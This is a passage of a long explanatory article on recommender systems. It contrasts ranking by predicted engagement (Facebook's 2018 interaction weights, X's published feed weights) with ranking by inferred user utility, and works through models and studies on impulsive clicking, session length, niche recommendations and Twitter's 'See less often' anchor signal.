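# Recommending by what users want rather than what they click: inferred desires and utility as objectives for recommender systems

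## What recommenders optimize, and why a click is not a desire

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a particular person, and in what order, from a stock too large for anyone to look through. Social media feeds, the next video on YouTube and the rows of films on Netflix all come from recommender systems. Most of these systems rank items by predicted engagement, meaning recorded behaviour towards an item, such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time and session length. A smaller line of work in economics, psychology and computer science treats engagement only as evidence of what the user wants or benefits from. Researchers in this area try to infer that hidden quantity from behaviour, survey answers and other traces, and rank items by the result. They usually call the quantity utility, which here means the benefit an item gives the user, in the user's own considered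 judgement.

### How a feed gets its order

Large feeds mostly follow the same steps. When someone opens the app, the system gathers recent posts from accounts the person follows, plus posts by strangers that a fast, rough model picks out of millions. A slower model then estimates how likely the person is to like each post, reply to it, share it, hide it and so on. A formula combines those estimates into one score per post, and the system sorts the posts by score. After some adjustments, such as lowering the score of the fourth post in a row from the same author, the top few dozen posts become the feed.

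The ranking formula is usually a weighted sum. For a user $u$ and an item $i$,

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_a w_a \, P(a \mid u,i)$$

where $a$ runs over the possible actions, $P(a \mid u,i)$ is the predicted probability that this user takes action $a$ on seeing the item, and $w_a$ is the weight of that action. The probabilities come from a model trained on past behaviour. The weights are a choice that people at the company make.

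Take two invented posts, a friend's photo from a hike and a stranger's furious complaint about parking fines, and suppose the model predicts the following for one user:

| | Like | Reply | "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiking photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Parking complaint | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

With weights of 1, 10 and −20, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.26 and the complaint scores 0.06 + 0.50 − 0.12 = 0.44, so the complaint ranks first. Cutting the weight on replies from 10 to 2 changes the scores to 0.18 and 0.04, which puts the photo first. The predictions are the same in both cases, and the ranking changes only because someone decided that a reply is worth less.

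### Facebook's weights of 2018

The best-documented historical example is Facebook's, because the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents about it. In late 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before, and in little more than a month the company built a new metric for its News Feed, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, CNN) gives the points for the first half of 2018. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without comment 5, an RSVP to an event 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, 2021) describes the same system but puts the RSVP at 30. A comment counted as significant if it had at least about five different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a closeness factor,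 which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. An insult of five different words from a stranger therefore earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, while a like earned 1 before this discount.

These points measured past interactions. Facebook used them to judge whether the feed was succeeding, and ordered posts to get as many points as it could.

Facebook based the weights partly on a survey of more than 69,000 people in five countries, which asked what feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. It also analysed experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how many new posts people would go on to write. The weights therefore drew partly on what people valued in an exchange and partly on what kept them posting. Neither is the same as what a reader gets out of seeing a post, and Jenna Burrell of the research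 nonprofit Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the document mentions no survey questions about the content itself. The weights also didn't always match the survey answers. Many users said they put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a bare reshare weighed as much as five likes.

Facebook gave reaction emojis their fivefold value because it took them as a sign that a post had made a stronger emotional impression, according to Nieman Lab (2021). At first all the reactions counted equally, including "angry". Facebook later cut "angry" to 1.5 points. In autumn 2020 it cut the value to zero, after discussing with its communications staff whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

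The change mostly worked by the company's business measures. It slowed the fall in comments and, in most tests, raised the number of people using Facebook daily. But Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had gone down. An internal analysis that November found that links with more negative comments also drew more clicks. Political parties complained too, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to go from 50% negative posts to 80%. The surveys and the comment analysis deserve more weight than this estimate, because the party was describing its own conduct and could easily blame Facebook for it.

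### X's released ranking code

X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its "For You" feed. In the January 2026 version, X described the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement, which is the formula above. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security-news site, reported that X published the actual weights on 13 August 2026. X has changed them several times since. The most recent set comes from a release after 24 November, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who reviews every release with the help of an AI model.

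| Predicted action | August 2026 | Late November 2026 or after |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| Replying | 5 (20 between mutual followers) | 20 between mutual followers |
| Sending it by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Liking | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
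| Muting the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reporting | −234 | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has received. Social Media Today presented some of the weights as points per action, and a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). X added a comment to the code the next day to explain how the weights work. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has probability $p$ of liking an average post, the possible like therefore adds $0.5p$ to the score, and the possible report subtracts less than $0.234p$.

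Each weight therefore reflects how much X values an action, and it also scales up rare actions so that they have an effect. Copying a link has a weight of 20, but nobody can tell from that number how much is because copying a link is a good sign about a post, how much is because people rarely do it, and how much is because links shared elsewhere bring people to X.

Small changes in the weights can greatly change a post's rank. With the August weights for likes, replies and "not interested", the hiking photo from the earlier example scores 0.064 and the parking complaint 0.021. With the newer weights for likes and "not interested", and the reply weight held at 5, the photo scores 0.080 and the complaint −0.042. According to the walk-through *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code puts a post with a negative total into a narrow band just above zero, below every post with a positive total. So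 the complaint would drop from second place to the bottom, though neither the post nor the user has changed.

X makes several other adjustments after the sum. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. An author's second post keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. A later step spreads out similar posts. The newest release also checks whether a post is labeled as fishing for replies. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies to such a post do not count. In effect, X concedes that a solicited reply is worse evidence than one freely given. Mick could not confirm that the rule is live, because the last switch that controls it is missing from the public code. Before the August release, the computer scientist John Thickstun called the published code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency,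 researchers say* (2026). The weights address much of that complaint, but some of it still stands because the switch is missing.

### Revealed preference and the ways a click can mislead

Anyone who defends such a formula as serving users, and not only the company, needs some version of revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they prefer. Economists associate it with Paul Samuelson, who argued in 1938 for basing consumer theory on observed choices. Behaviour is plentiful and easy to record, and people don't click to impress a survey-taker. The assumption is also often right, since someone who has watched all five seasons of a drama probably likes it.

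A click is much weaker evidence than five seasons, though, because people click for many reasons besides wanting something. They click on impulse. They click out of curiosity on a headline that withholds its main fact, then feel cheated. They click because they are angry and want to tell the author so. Someone who sees a rumour that their bank is failing will open it at once to check whether it is true, but won't want ten more rumours about banks. People also click on things because the recommender put them at the top.

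These errors don't cancel out, because a system that searches millions of posts for the highest predicted click rate tends to select the ones people click on but don't want. Publishers who track their metrics will then write more of them. The parties and publishers on Facebook described this process from their own experience.

### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) gives the fullest statement of the difficulty. It distinguishes tasks where the goal is to predict behaviour from tasks where the goal is to infer a mental state that the data do not record. The second kind requires working backwards from behaviour to the mental state that produced it, which the paper calls inversion.

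Their main example is an imaginary "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks itself. It reliably keeps milk in stock. But the owner cannot resist Doritos, and used to limit themselves by buying only a few small bags. Because the Doritos always run out, the pantry orders larger bags, then more of them. It predicts what the owner will eat very accurately, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to and is not sure the pantry would be worth having even if it were free.

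Kleinberg et al. also compare behavioural data to sonar echoes. A submarine commander cannot see outside and has only the times that sound pulses take to return. Converting those times into distances requires knowing how fast sound travels in water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. A recommender likewise needs a theory of how mental states lead to clicks. Kleinberg et al. see an added difficulty with behavioural data, which seem to need no interpretation.

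They argue that more behavioural data alone therefore cannot solve the problem. Suppose a user opens 60% of the celebrity gossip in their feed. They may be glad to have read every piece they open. Or they may be glad to read only 20% of the gossip, and open that 20% plus, on impulse, half of the remaining 80% (0.20 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.60). In the second case, two thirds of what they open is a waste of their time. Both cases produce the same click rate, so more clicks would make the estimate of that rate more precise but would not show which case is true.

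Inferring what users want from their clicks would be easier with an assumption about how clicks arise, or with another kind of data. Kleinberg et al. suggest comparing behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. Reading an article to the end takes more deliberation than opening it, for example, so impulse is probably influencing users where the two diverge. They also suggest surveying a small sample of users to learn how behaviour relates to satisfaction, then applying that relation to everyone else. Both methods still require assumptions. Even the least automatic behaviour on record may be partly automatic, and extrapolating beyond it requires a mathematical model of how the bias shrinks as deliberation grows. Kleinberg et al. complain that psychologists usually report the direction of such effects but seldom their size.

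Adding more signals to the weighted sum isn't enough either. Balancing several objectives, such as the shortest route against the least fuel, works when one can measure each of them. If none of the measured signals is the thing one cares about, weighting them cleverly doesn't produce it. This seems logically right, and it applies to formulas like X's. However many actions such a formula predicts, interpreting each one requires information from outside the behavioural data.

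As evidence that the problem does damage in practice, they cite a 2022 audit of Facebook that two of the four carried out with other colleagues. The feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower in the United States, and posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users in India, even after allowing for interest in the content. When asked directly, the same users valued posts from both groups about equally. The list of suggested new friends, where people choose more slowly, showed no such pattern. That comparison is only suggestive, since the two features differ in many other ways. A laboratory experiment in which time pressure seemed to increase the bias gives stronger support to the idea that quick, automatic clicking is to blame.

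Inversion has partly worked in search engines, where a simple model of attention makes click counts more useful. Researchers used eye-tracking to measure how much more often people look at results near the top of the page, and corrected the click counts for it. If users look at the first result 80% of the time and the fifth only 20%, and both get the same number of clicks, then the fifth appeals to four times as large a share of the users who see it.

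### The vocabulary of measurement

Social scientists had terms for this problem long before recommender systems existed. A latent construct is a quantity that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from data. Intelligence is the classic example, and desire and satisfaction are others. An operationalization is the concrete measurement that stands for the construct. At Facebook in 2018, the construct was the meaningfulness of an interaction, and the operationalization was the table of points.

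Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is meant to capture. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, was making a complaint about validity when he wrote to Facebook that "MSI ranking isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions". (BuzzFeed lived off Facebook traffic, so he was hardly neutral, but Facebook's own data scientists came to a similar view.)

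Identification is a proof that, under stated assumptions, the data allow only one value of the hidden quantity. In the gossip example, the quantity is not identified, because 60% and 20% fit the data equally well. If we assume that this user opens half of all unwanted gossip on impulse, only 20% fits. A researcher may also identify the quantity with an anchor variable, one trusted signal whose relation to the construct is assumed known. Identification does not guarantee validity, because if the assumption about impulse is false, the estimate of 20% is wrong even though the proof is correct.

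### Hidden variables as features and as objectives

Nearly every modern recommender already contains hidden variables, but they are internal features that help predict engagement, not the objective the system ranks by. X's model, for example, represents each viewer by a learned list of numbers together with their recent activity. Some of those numbers may well correspond to something like a taste for football, but the model learns them because they help predict clicks, likes and replies, and the feed ranks posts by those predictions.

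The alternative is to make the hidden variable the objective, so that the score is the system's best estimate of the utility itself:

$$\text{score}(u,i) = E[\,U(u,i) \mid \text{evidence}\,]$$

The two uses can lead to opposite feeds. Suppose a model infers that a user is very prone to clicking impulsively on gossip late at night. A system that ranks by predicted clicks can use this as a feature to improve its predictions, which moves gossip up the feed at that hour. A system that ranks by estimated utility would instead discount the late-night clicks, which moves gossip down.

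### Four things "want" can mean

Even with perfect inference there would remain the question of what to infer. Imagine someone at half past eleven at night, at the end of an episode, with the next one about to start. "What the user wants" could be any of these:

- The momentary urge. They want the next episode now.
- The considered preference. If someone had asked them at dinner, they would have said one episode and then bed. Psychologists often put the urge down to System 1, an impulsive decision process, and this preference to System 2, a deliberate one.
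- Satisfaction afterwards. The next morning they may regret the second episode, or may be very glad they saw it.
- Long-term benefit. Over a year the habit may cost them sleep, or may give them something to talk about with a lonely brother.

A click at the moment of choice is fairly direct evidence of the urge and increasingly indirect evidence of the other three. Kleinberg et al. opt for the considered preference. They use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they deliberated more, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. Their choice is reasonable, but people can be too strict when they deliberate, and they do enjoy things they would never have planned. Long-term benefit is the hardest of the four to handle. It may differ from anything the user would say at any point, and a company that ranks by it against the user's own judgement is deciding for them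 rather than finding out what they want.

In *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (2016), an early paper on this problem, Michael Ekstrand and Martijn Willemsen argued that the field relied too heavily on revealed preferences, which are inferred from what users do, and that recommenders should also use stated preferences, which are what users say they want. Stated preferences have their own problems. Most users ignore surveys, memory is poor, and people like to claim more serious tastes than they have, for example by saying that they read long articles about foreign policy.

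## A model in which longer sessions can mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can observe only how long each session lasts. The model leaves out the motive people often blame for bad feeds, which is that an advertising business earns more when users stay longer. The platform can still make its users worse off because it faces the inversion problem, which the three researchers described in general terms with Jens Ludwig a year later.

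### One user, two decision-makers

In the model, a user goes through a stream of posts or videos one at a time, while the impulsive System 1 and the deliberate System 2 share the decision to continue. System 1 reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. System 2 looks ahead. It decides whether to open the app and, whenever System 1 has not already acted, whether to stay. The terms come from psychology, but the model draws more on economic theories of self-control that treat a person as two selves in conflict.

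Four numbers describe the user's situation:

- The value $v$ is the average benefit of an item to System 2, as long as System 2 is still interested.
- The outside option $W$ is what the user would get from spending the same time on something else, such as sleep. An item's net benefit is therefore $v - W$.
- The span $q$ is the probability, after each item, that System 2 still wants more. Once its interest ends, further items are worth nothing to it.
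- The moreishness $p$ is the probability that an item makes the user impulsively consume the next one. (British people call a snack moreish if it is hard to stop eating.)

### Session length and utility

A session has two phases. In the first, System 2 still wants more, and the user consumes an expected $L$ items. After one item, the user is back in the starting position with probability $q$, so $L = 1 + qL$, which gives $L = 1/(1-q)$. Each of these items has an average net benefit of $v - W$.

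The second phase starts when System 2 has had enough. If the last item didn't appeal to System 1, the user leaves at once. Otherwise, with probability $p$, the user consumes another item and runs the same risk again. The expected number of these unwanted items, $M$, satisfies $M = p(1 + M)$, so $M = p/(1-p)$. Each one brings no benefit and costs $W$. Adding the two phases gives the expected utility $S$ and the expected session length $T$:

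$$E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the first expression is negative, System 2 foresees this and the user never opens the app, so both quantities are zero.

The terms with $p$ have opposite signs in the two formulas. Take $W = 1$ and $v = 2$, and compare three feeds:

| | Span $q$ | Moreishness $p$ | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
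| Original feed | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish feed | 0.9 | 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| Feed with longer span | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Suppose the platform tests each of the two new feeds against the original on a random sample of users. Session length doubles in both tests, but one feed doubles users' net benefit from the app while the other reduces it to zero. The platform cannot tell the two feeds apart by session length, however many users it tests.

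### Why users quit abruptly

Now suppose the platform gradually raises the moreishness of the original feed. At $p = 0.5$, sessions average 11 items and utility is 9. At $p = 0.8$ the figures are 14 and 6, and at $p = 0.9$ they are 19 and 1. Each extra item lowers the user's utility by one, but the platform records the longer sessions as an improvement. Just past $p = 10/11$, utility becomes negative and session length drops from 20 to zero.

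Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove that this always happens when only moreishness changes. The setting with the longest sessions is exactly the one where utility reaches zero. They connect this result to heavy users who announce one day that they are deleting their accounts. These departures would baffle a platform's operators if they measured happiness by session length, because the users about to leave would appear to be the most satisfied.

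### The content manifold

Platforms choose content by features they can observe, such as topic, length or tone, so they can't adjust $p$ directly. Each choice comes with its own combination of $p$, $q$ and $v$. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of achievable combinations the content manifold, and they compare manifolds to kinds of food. Refilling the salad bowl at a party is probably a favour to the guests, while refilling the crisps may repeat the smart pantry's mistake with the Doritos.

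Content that appeals to impulse is often more enjoyable too, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that $v = 2 + p$, with $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$ as before. Increasing $p$ from 0 to about 0.68 then raises utility from 10 to 14.7 and session length from 10 to 12.2 items. Up to that point, a platform that pursues longer sessions also helps its users. As $p$ rises further, sessions grow to 29.5 items while utility falls to zero.

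They also prove that longer sessions can mean lower utility in only two ways. Either the content that maximizes session length is more moreish than the content that maximizes utility, or it has a longer span and a lower value. The second case can occur without impulsiveness. For example, suppose someone wants to fix a tap. With a concise tutorial ($v = 3$, $q = 0.5$), they watch 2 videos on average and gain 4. With a padded series ($v = 1.3$, $q = 0.9$), they watch 10 on average and gain only 3. Each part of the padded series is worth watching, but with a better series they would have finished sooner.

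Conversely, session length is a safe target if nothing on the platform is very moreish and all content has roughly equal value. If $p$ never exceeds 0.1, values stay within 0.05 of 2, and the best feed has sessions of 10 items, then the user loses at most about 1.2 of roughly 10 units of utility when the platform maximizes session length. A platform can rely on this bound only if it already knows those limits hold, which it can't learn from session length alone.

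In an extension of the model, the user picks the next video from a menu of thumbnails, any of which may trigger System 1. If each thumbnail has an independent 10% chance of doing so, a menu of ten has a 65% chance. A larger menu also offers System 2 better options. Choosing the menu size that maximizes session length usually gives too large a menu, although the paper includes a counterexample in which the larger menu is better for the user and leads to shorter sessions.

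### What a little extra data can add

Platforms can learn something about their manifold from small amounts of other data, for example by asking people after a session how worthwhile it was and comparing the answers across session lengths. In the feed with the longer span, average utility is 20 after 20 items and 100 after 100. In the moreish feed, it is about 0.3 after 20 items and −15 after 100. The two feeds have the same average session length, but a few thousand survey answers could be enough to distinguish them. Utility eventually rises with session length if $q$ is greater than $p$, and eventually falls if $p$ is greater than $q$. If it rises at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

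This test works less well when users differ. The people who like an app most may also stay longest, which would make survey scores rise with session length even if everyone stays longer than they want to.

A platform could also ask users how long they had wanted to stay. Users of the moreish feed wanted 10 items and consumed 20. The excess of 10 equals $p/(1-p)$, so $p$ is 10/11. The excess is therefore a useful diagnostic, but it is a poor objective because the surest way to eliminate it is to make all users leave.

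Return visits provide information that session length lacks, because System 2 alone decides whether to open the app. Longer sessions combined with fewer active users therefore suggest moreishness. Autoplay, by contrast, keeps System 2 out of the decision to keep watching. If turning it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

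The effect of break reminders on session length can show which kind of feed a platform has. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a reminder as an item with low value, low moreishness and a long span, because it doesn't satisfy anyone's interest. They show that mixing kinds of content averages their parameters. Suppose each item in the moreish feed has a 1 in 11 chance of being a reminder with $v = 0$, $p = 0$ and $q = 1$. Session length falls from 20 to 15.8, and utility rises from 0 to 4.2. In the feed with the longer span, the same reminders don't shorten sessions, and they lower utility only from 20 to 18.

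The paper acknowledges that all of these methods depend on prior beliefs about psychology, for instance that autoplay raises moreishness rather than just saving people a click.

### Choices that hide how much someone likes an item

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, find a similar gap between engagement and utility in a model where users have no self-control problem and always choose what is best for them. The gap arises because a choice shows which option a user prefers but reveals little about how much they prefer it.

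In the model, a platform repeatedly recommends two items, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items have a moderate value for everyone, say 1. Niche items are worth −1 to most people and $(1-r)/r$ to a small fraction $r$ of users. If $r$ is 1%, that value is 99. The average value of a niche item across all users is zero for any $r$, the same as choosing nothing. Each option also has some random variation, so people don't always make the same choice.

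When both recommendations are popular items, the user picks one of them 84% of the time. If a niche item replaces one of them, a devoted niche fan will pick it almost every time. This raises the fan's engagement only from 84% to about 100%, but it raises their utility from less than 2 to about 99. For everyone else, the same replacement reduces engagement to 76%. If fans are rare enough, a platform that maximizes engagement will never show anyone a niche item, so it will never learn who the fans are.

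Besbes and colleagues propose a policy that starts by showing one popular and one niche item. It updates the probability that the user is a fan after each choice, and shows only popular items once that probability falls below its starting value. When fans are very rare, a single failure to choose the niche item is enough for the policy to stop showing niche items, so most users see just one. The policy never measures utility, but in the limit of very rare fans it raises average utility considerably. The loss of engagement depends on the discount factor $\delta$, which is the weight the platform gives to future choices. It ranges from 0, where only the current choice counts, to nearly 1, where later choices count almost as much.

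| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

These utility gains depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Each fan's enjoyment of the niche item is assumed to grow without limit as fans become rarer. The whole average gain goes to this tiny minority, while everyone else loses a little, and the result requires adding up benefits across people. In simulations, Besbes and colleagues relax some of the assumptions. They let niche values vary continuously and use a simpler policy, which shows a mixture for a fixed number of rounds and then whichever type the user chose more often. This policy still raises utility with little loss of engagement for a forward-looking platform, provided that strong liking for niche items is rare enough.

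The main lesson is that a recommender risks little by trying unusual items when it shows a familiar one beside them. The arithmetic seems sound to me, but the lesson relies on revealed preference. If some of the unusual items are moreish, a user may choose them repeatedly on impulse, and the policy will classify that user as a fan. Besbes and colleagues leave such inconsistent preferences to future work.

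### The Facebook audit

Neither model uses data from a real platform. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested the premise that algorithms trained on quick, automatic behaviour depart further from what people say they want. Kleinberg et al. cited this audit in support of the inversion problem.

In the United States, 662 Facebook users shared their screens over Zoom while research assistants recorded the first 60 posts in their News Feed. For each post by a person, the users rated how much they wanted to see it, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to [see]"), and the assistants noted the poster's apparent race. Posts by people of the user's own race ranked 1.19 slots higher than other posts with the same rating (standard error 0.21). Among 200 users in India, posts by people of the user's own religion, Hindu or Muslim, ranked 1.11 slots higher (standard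 error 0.40).

The researchers compared this with People You May Know, Facebook's list of suggested friends. In a separate survey of 300 people, respondents said they deliberated more when adding a friend than when interacting with posts. Among the 436 American users whose suggestions the team recorded, own-group suggestions ranked no higher than others, and the data rule out an advantage of more than 0.19 slots. The estimate for India was also small but far less precise.

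For 104 of the American users, the team also recorded the last ten posts each user had reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race had written 59.9% of these posts, 50.5% of the first ten posts in the feed, and 44.7% of the ten posts the user rated highest. The feed thus fell between what users engaged with and what they said they wanted. Some of the bias in behaviour may come from the feed itself, since people can only react to posts they see.

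Social desirability could have biased the answers, because few people want to appear prejudiced. But the researchers didn't tell participants that the study concerned race, and none of the 50 they asked to guess its purpose mentioned race. The difference also remained when they looked only at posts by people outside the user's family. The comparison with suggested friends has a further weakness. Users rated how familiar each person was, not how much they wanted that person as a friend, so the two tests hold different things constant.

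To isolate the effect of haste, the team ran laboratory experiments in which people chose films recommended by strangers. They randomly assigned names that suggested the strangers' race and gender, and gave some participants 5 minutes with a fast-moving countdown and others 15 minutes with a slow one. In the first experiment, with 981 people, participants favoured recommendations from their own group by 3.1 percentage points when rushed and 1.4 when not. In the second, with 753 white men, they did so by 0.5 points when rushed and 0.8 when not. Neither of these last two figures was statistically significant, and the difference between them was in the opposite direction from the first experiment.

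Algorithms trained on the rushed choices nevertheless favoured the participant's own group more strongly in both experiments, by 2.7 slots compared with about 1 in the first and 3.3 compared with 1.9 in the second. Agan and colleagues argue that algorithms average out noise and so expose a bias that is hard to see in individual choices. That is possible, but a ranking also turns tiny differences in predicted clicks into whole slots, and chance differences between the two training samples could produce the same result.

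Agan (2025) set out two larger experiments in a trial registration also called *Automating Automaticity*. Each has 1,600 white men, with a 5-minute rush in one experiment and a 1-minute rush in the other. The registration lists no results. It gives 2.1 percentage points as the smallest effect of haste that the design can reliably detect. The first experiment found an effect of 1.7 points, so the larger ones could miss an effect of that size.

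The audit is good evidence that Facebook's feed departed from what users said they wanted, and weaker evidence that automatic behaviour was the reason. It doesn't measure moreishness or test the prediction about session length. *Frictions in News Consumption* by Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025) gives some reason to take stated preferences seriously. Their interventions brought the mix of news that social media users received closer to what those users said they preferred, and the change lasted for more than a month. If users hadn't meant what they said, they would probably have returned to their old mix sooner.

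### How well the model's assumptions hold

The two-system model assumes that each item is drawn independently from the same distribution. Real feeds put the most promising items first and respond to what the user does during the session. Kleinberg and colleagues reply that a session uses up only a small part of the available content, so the quality of the items need not change much. That seems reasonable for a huge video app but less so for a feed of posts by thirty friends.

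The abrupt quitting depends on the assumption that a user who is still interested has the same prospects after the fiftieth item as after the first, so staying is worthwhile either always or never. In an appendix, the researchers let the value of items shrink steadily during the session. As moreishness rises, System 2 then leaves earlier when it gets the chance. Average session length rises, drops a little, and rises again, so the platform would see some warning signs before the user quit altogether.

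The model also makes the strong assumption that System 2 correctly estimates the average utility of a visit, though it need not know $p$ or $q$. If the original feed's moreishness has risen to 0.95 but a user believes it is only 0.8, they expect a utility of 6, get −9, and keep coming back for sessions of 29 items. The platform can do real harm to such users without their ever quitting. However, people who open an app every day have many chances to learn what a visit is worth.

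The Hamilton Project, an economic policy initiative at the Brookings Institution, describes an experiment in which researchers offered participants a tool for setting daily limits on their social media apps. Participants were neither required nor paid to use it, but 89% did, and the offer persistently lowered social media use. Many people evidently know they have a problem, as the model requires. In another part of the experiment, the researchers paid people to cut down for three weeks, and their use stayed lower after the payments ended. So people's current use affects their later use, which the model leaves out because its user has no habits.

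Users may also try to train the algorithm. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) keeps the division between the two systems but lets System 2 steer future recommendations by deciding when to engage. In its example, someone wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. They choose the first song, then autoplay takes over and System 1 determines how long they listen. Sessions last longer when the platform plays the singer, so it has a reason to do so, and the user has to counteract this by being selective about when to listen at all.

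The most consequential assumption is that only System 2 counts as the user, a value judgement that affects how bad the moreish feed is. Suppose each of the feed's 10 unwanted items gives the user some enjoyment $e$ that System 2 ignores. Counting this enjoyment raises the feed's utility from 0 to $10e$. At $e = 0.5$ the feed is half as good as the original, and at $e = 1$ it is just as good. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Pink propose a more demanding standard, "reflective equilibrium", which is what people would choose with their most considered judgement and all the information available at the time. Someone who reflected this way might well decide that an hour of silly videos was worth it. Session data can't show whether it was worth it, because in the model System 2 ignores $e$ when deciding whether to visit, and the user behaves the same way whatever $e$ is.

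## Twitter notifications: inferring value from one trusted signal

Session length cannot distinguish a good feed from one that is merely hard to stop scrolling, because interest and impulse both make sessions longer. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) chose one behaviour that is hard to misread and used it to interpret all the others. Twitter let users press "See less often" on a notification. The researchers, who all worked for Twitter in some capacity, assumed that nobody presses this button on a notification they value. They then used how often presses accompany clicks, replies and retweets to estimate how strongly each of those behaviours indicates value.

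The button is therefore their anchor variable. Strong, explicit reactions, such as reporting or upvoting a post, are other natural candidates. The choice of anchor also helps determine what "value", their word for utility, means in practice. On Twitter, value came to mean roughly the opposite of what people ask to see less of.

### A hidden yes or no

The model represents value as a variable $V$, which is 1 if the user values a notification and 0 if not. Nobody observes $V$. Twitter does observe the button, $A$, and a list $B$ of other behaviours, each of which also either happens or doesn't. The objective is

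$$P(V=1 \mid A, B),$$

the probability that the user values the notification, given everything they did with it.

Twitter has to choose a notification before the user reacts to it, so it would need to combine this quantity with predictions of the user's behaviour. For each pattern of behaviour, the system could multiply the pattern's predicted probability by the probability of value given that pattern, then add up the results. This method would replace the hand-set weights of an ordinary ranking formula and be more flexible, because a weighted sum gives a behaviour the same number of points whatever else the user did.

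The behaviours depend on each other, since nobody can reply to a tweet without first seeing it. Milli and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first. Users could open a Twitter notification from the phone's home screen or click on it in the app's notifications tab, which also had the "See less often" button. They could then reply, retweet, quote, favourite, follow a link, watch a video, or linger for more than 6, 12 or 20 seconds. The network also includes whether they then spent many active minutes in the app and whether they turned off phone notifications within a day. Value has an arrow to every behaviour except looking at the notifications tab, which people do for many reasons.

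### From button presses to probabilities

Suppose users press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value, and never on those they do. Suppose also that they press it on 0.5% of the notifications that they click on, read for six seconds and otherwise leave alone. Only unvalued notifications get presses, at a rate of 2%, so a quarter of this group (0.5/2) must be unvalued. The probability that a user values a notification with this pattern is therefore 75%.

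Twitter learns very little about a single notification when a user doesn't press the button. Among 10,000 notifications with this pattern, 2,500 are unvalued, and users press the button on 50 of these. Of the remaining 9,950, 2,450 are unvalued, or 24.6% compared with 25% overall. The button is useful mainly for calibrating the other behaviours.

The general calculation has the same form. For a pattern $b$, let $p_0$ be the press rate on unvalued notifications and $p_1$ the press rate on valued ones. Let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the shares of all notifications that show the pattern and are unvalued or valued. Then

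$$\begin{pmatrix} P(b, A=0) \\ P(b, A=1) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1-p_0 & 1-p_1 \\ p_0 & p_1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} m_0 \\ m_1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Twitter can count the two numbers on the left. If it also knows the press rates, it can solve the two equations for $m_0$ and $m_1$ by inverting the matrix. This works if the determinant, $p_1 - p_0$, is not zero, which means that value must affect how often people press. If $r$ is the press rate for the whole pattern, the unvalued share is $(r - p_1)/(p_0 - p_1)$, which is 0.5/2 in the example.

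Repeating this for every pattern gives the identification theorem. If the press rate differs between valued and unvalued notifications under every pattern, then the observed behaviours and the press rates $P(A \mid V, B)$ uniquely determine $P(V \mid A, B)$. Milli and colleagues took the method from epidemiology, where researchers use it to correct measurements with known error rates.

### Where the press rates come from

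The theorem moves the difficulty to the press rates, which nobody can observe because they depend on $V$. Milli and colleagues make three assumptions about the anchor to get around this:

1. The anchor is sensitive to value, whatever else the user has done. The theorem above already needs this.
2. The anchor has no children, meaning that no other behaviour in the network depends on it. This is plausible for a button that people usually press last.
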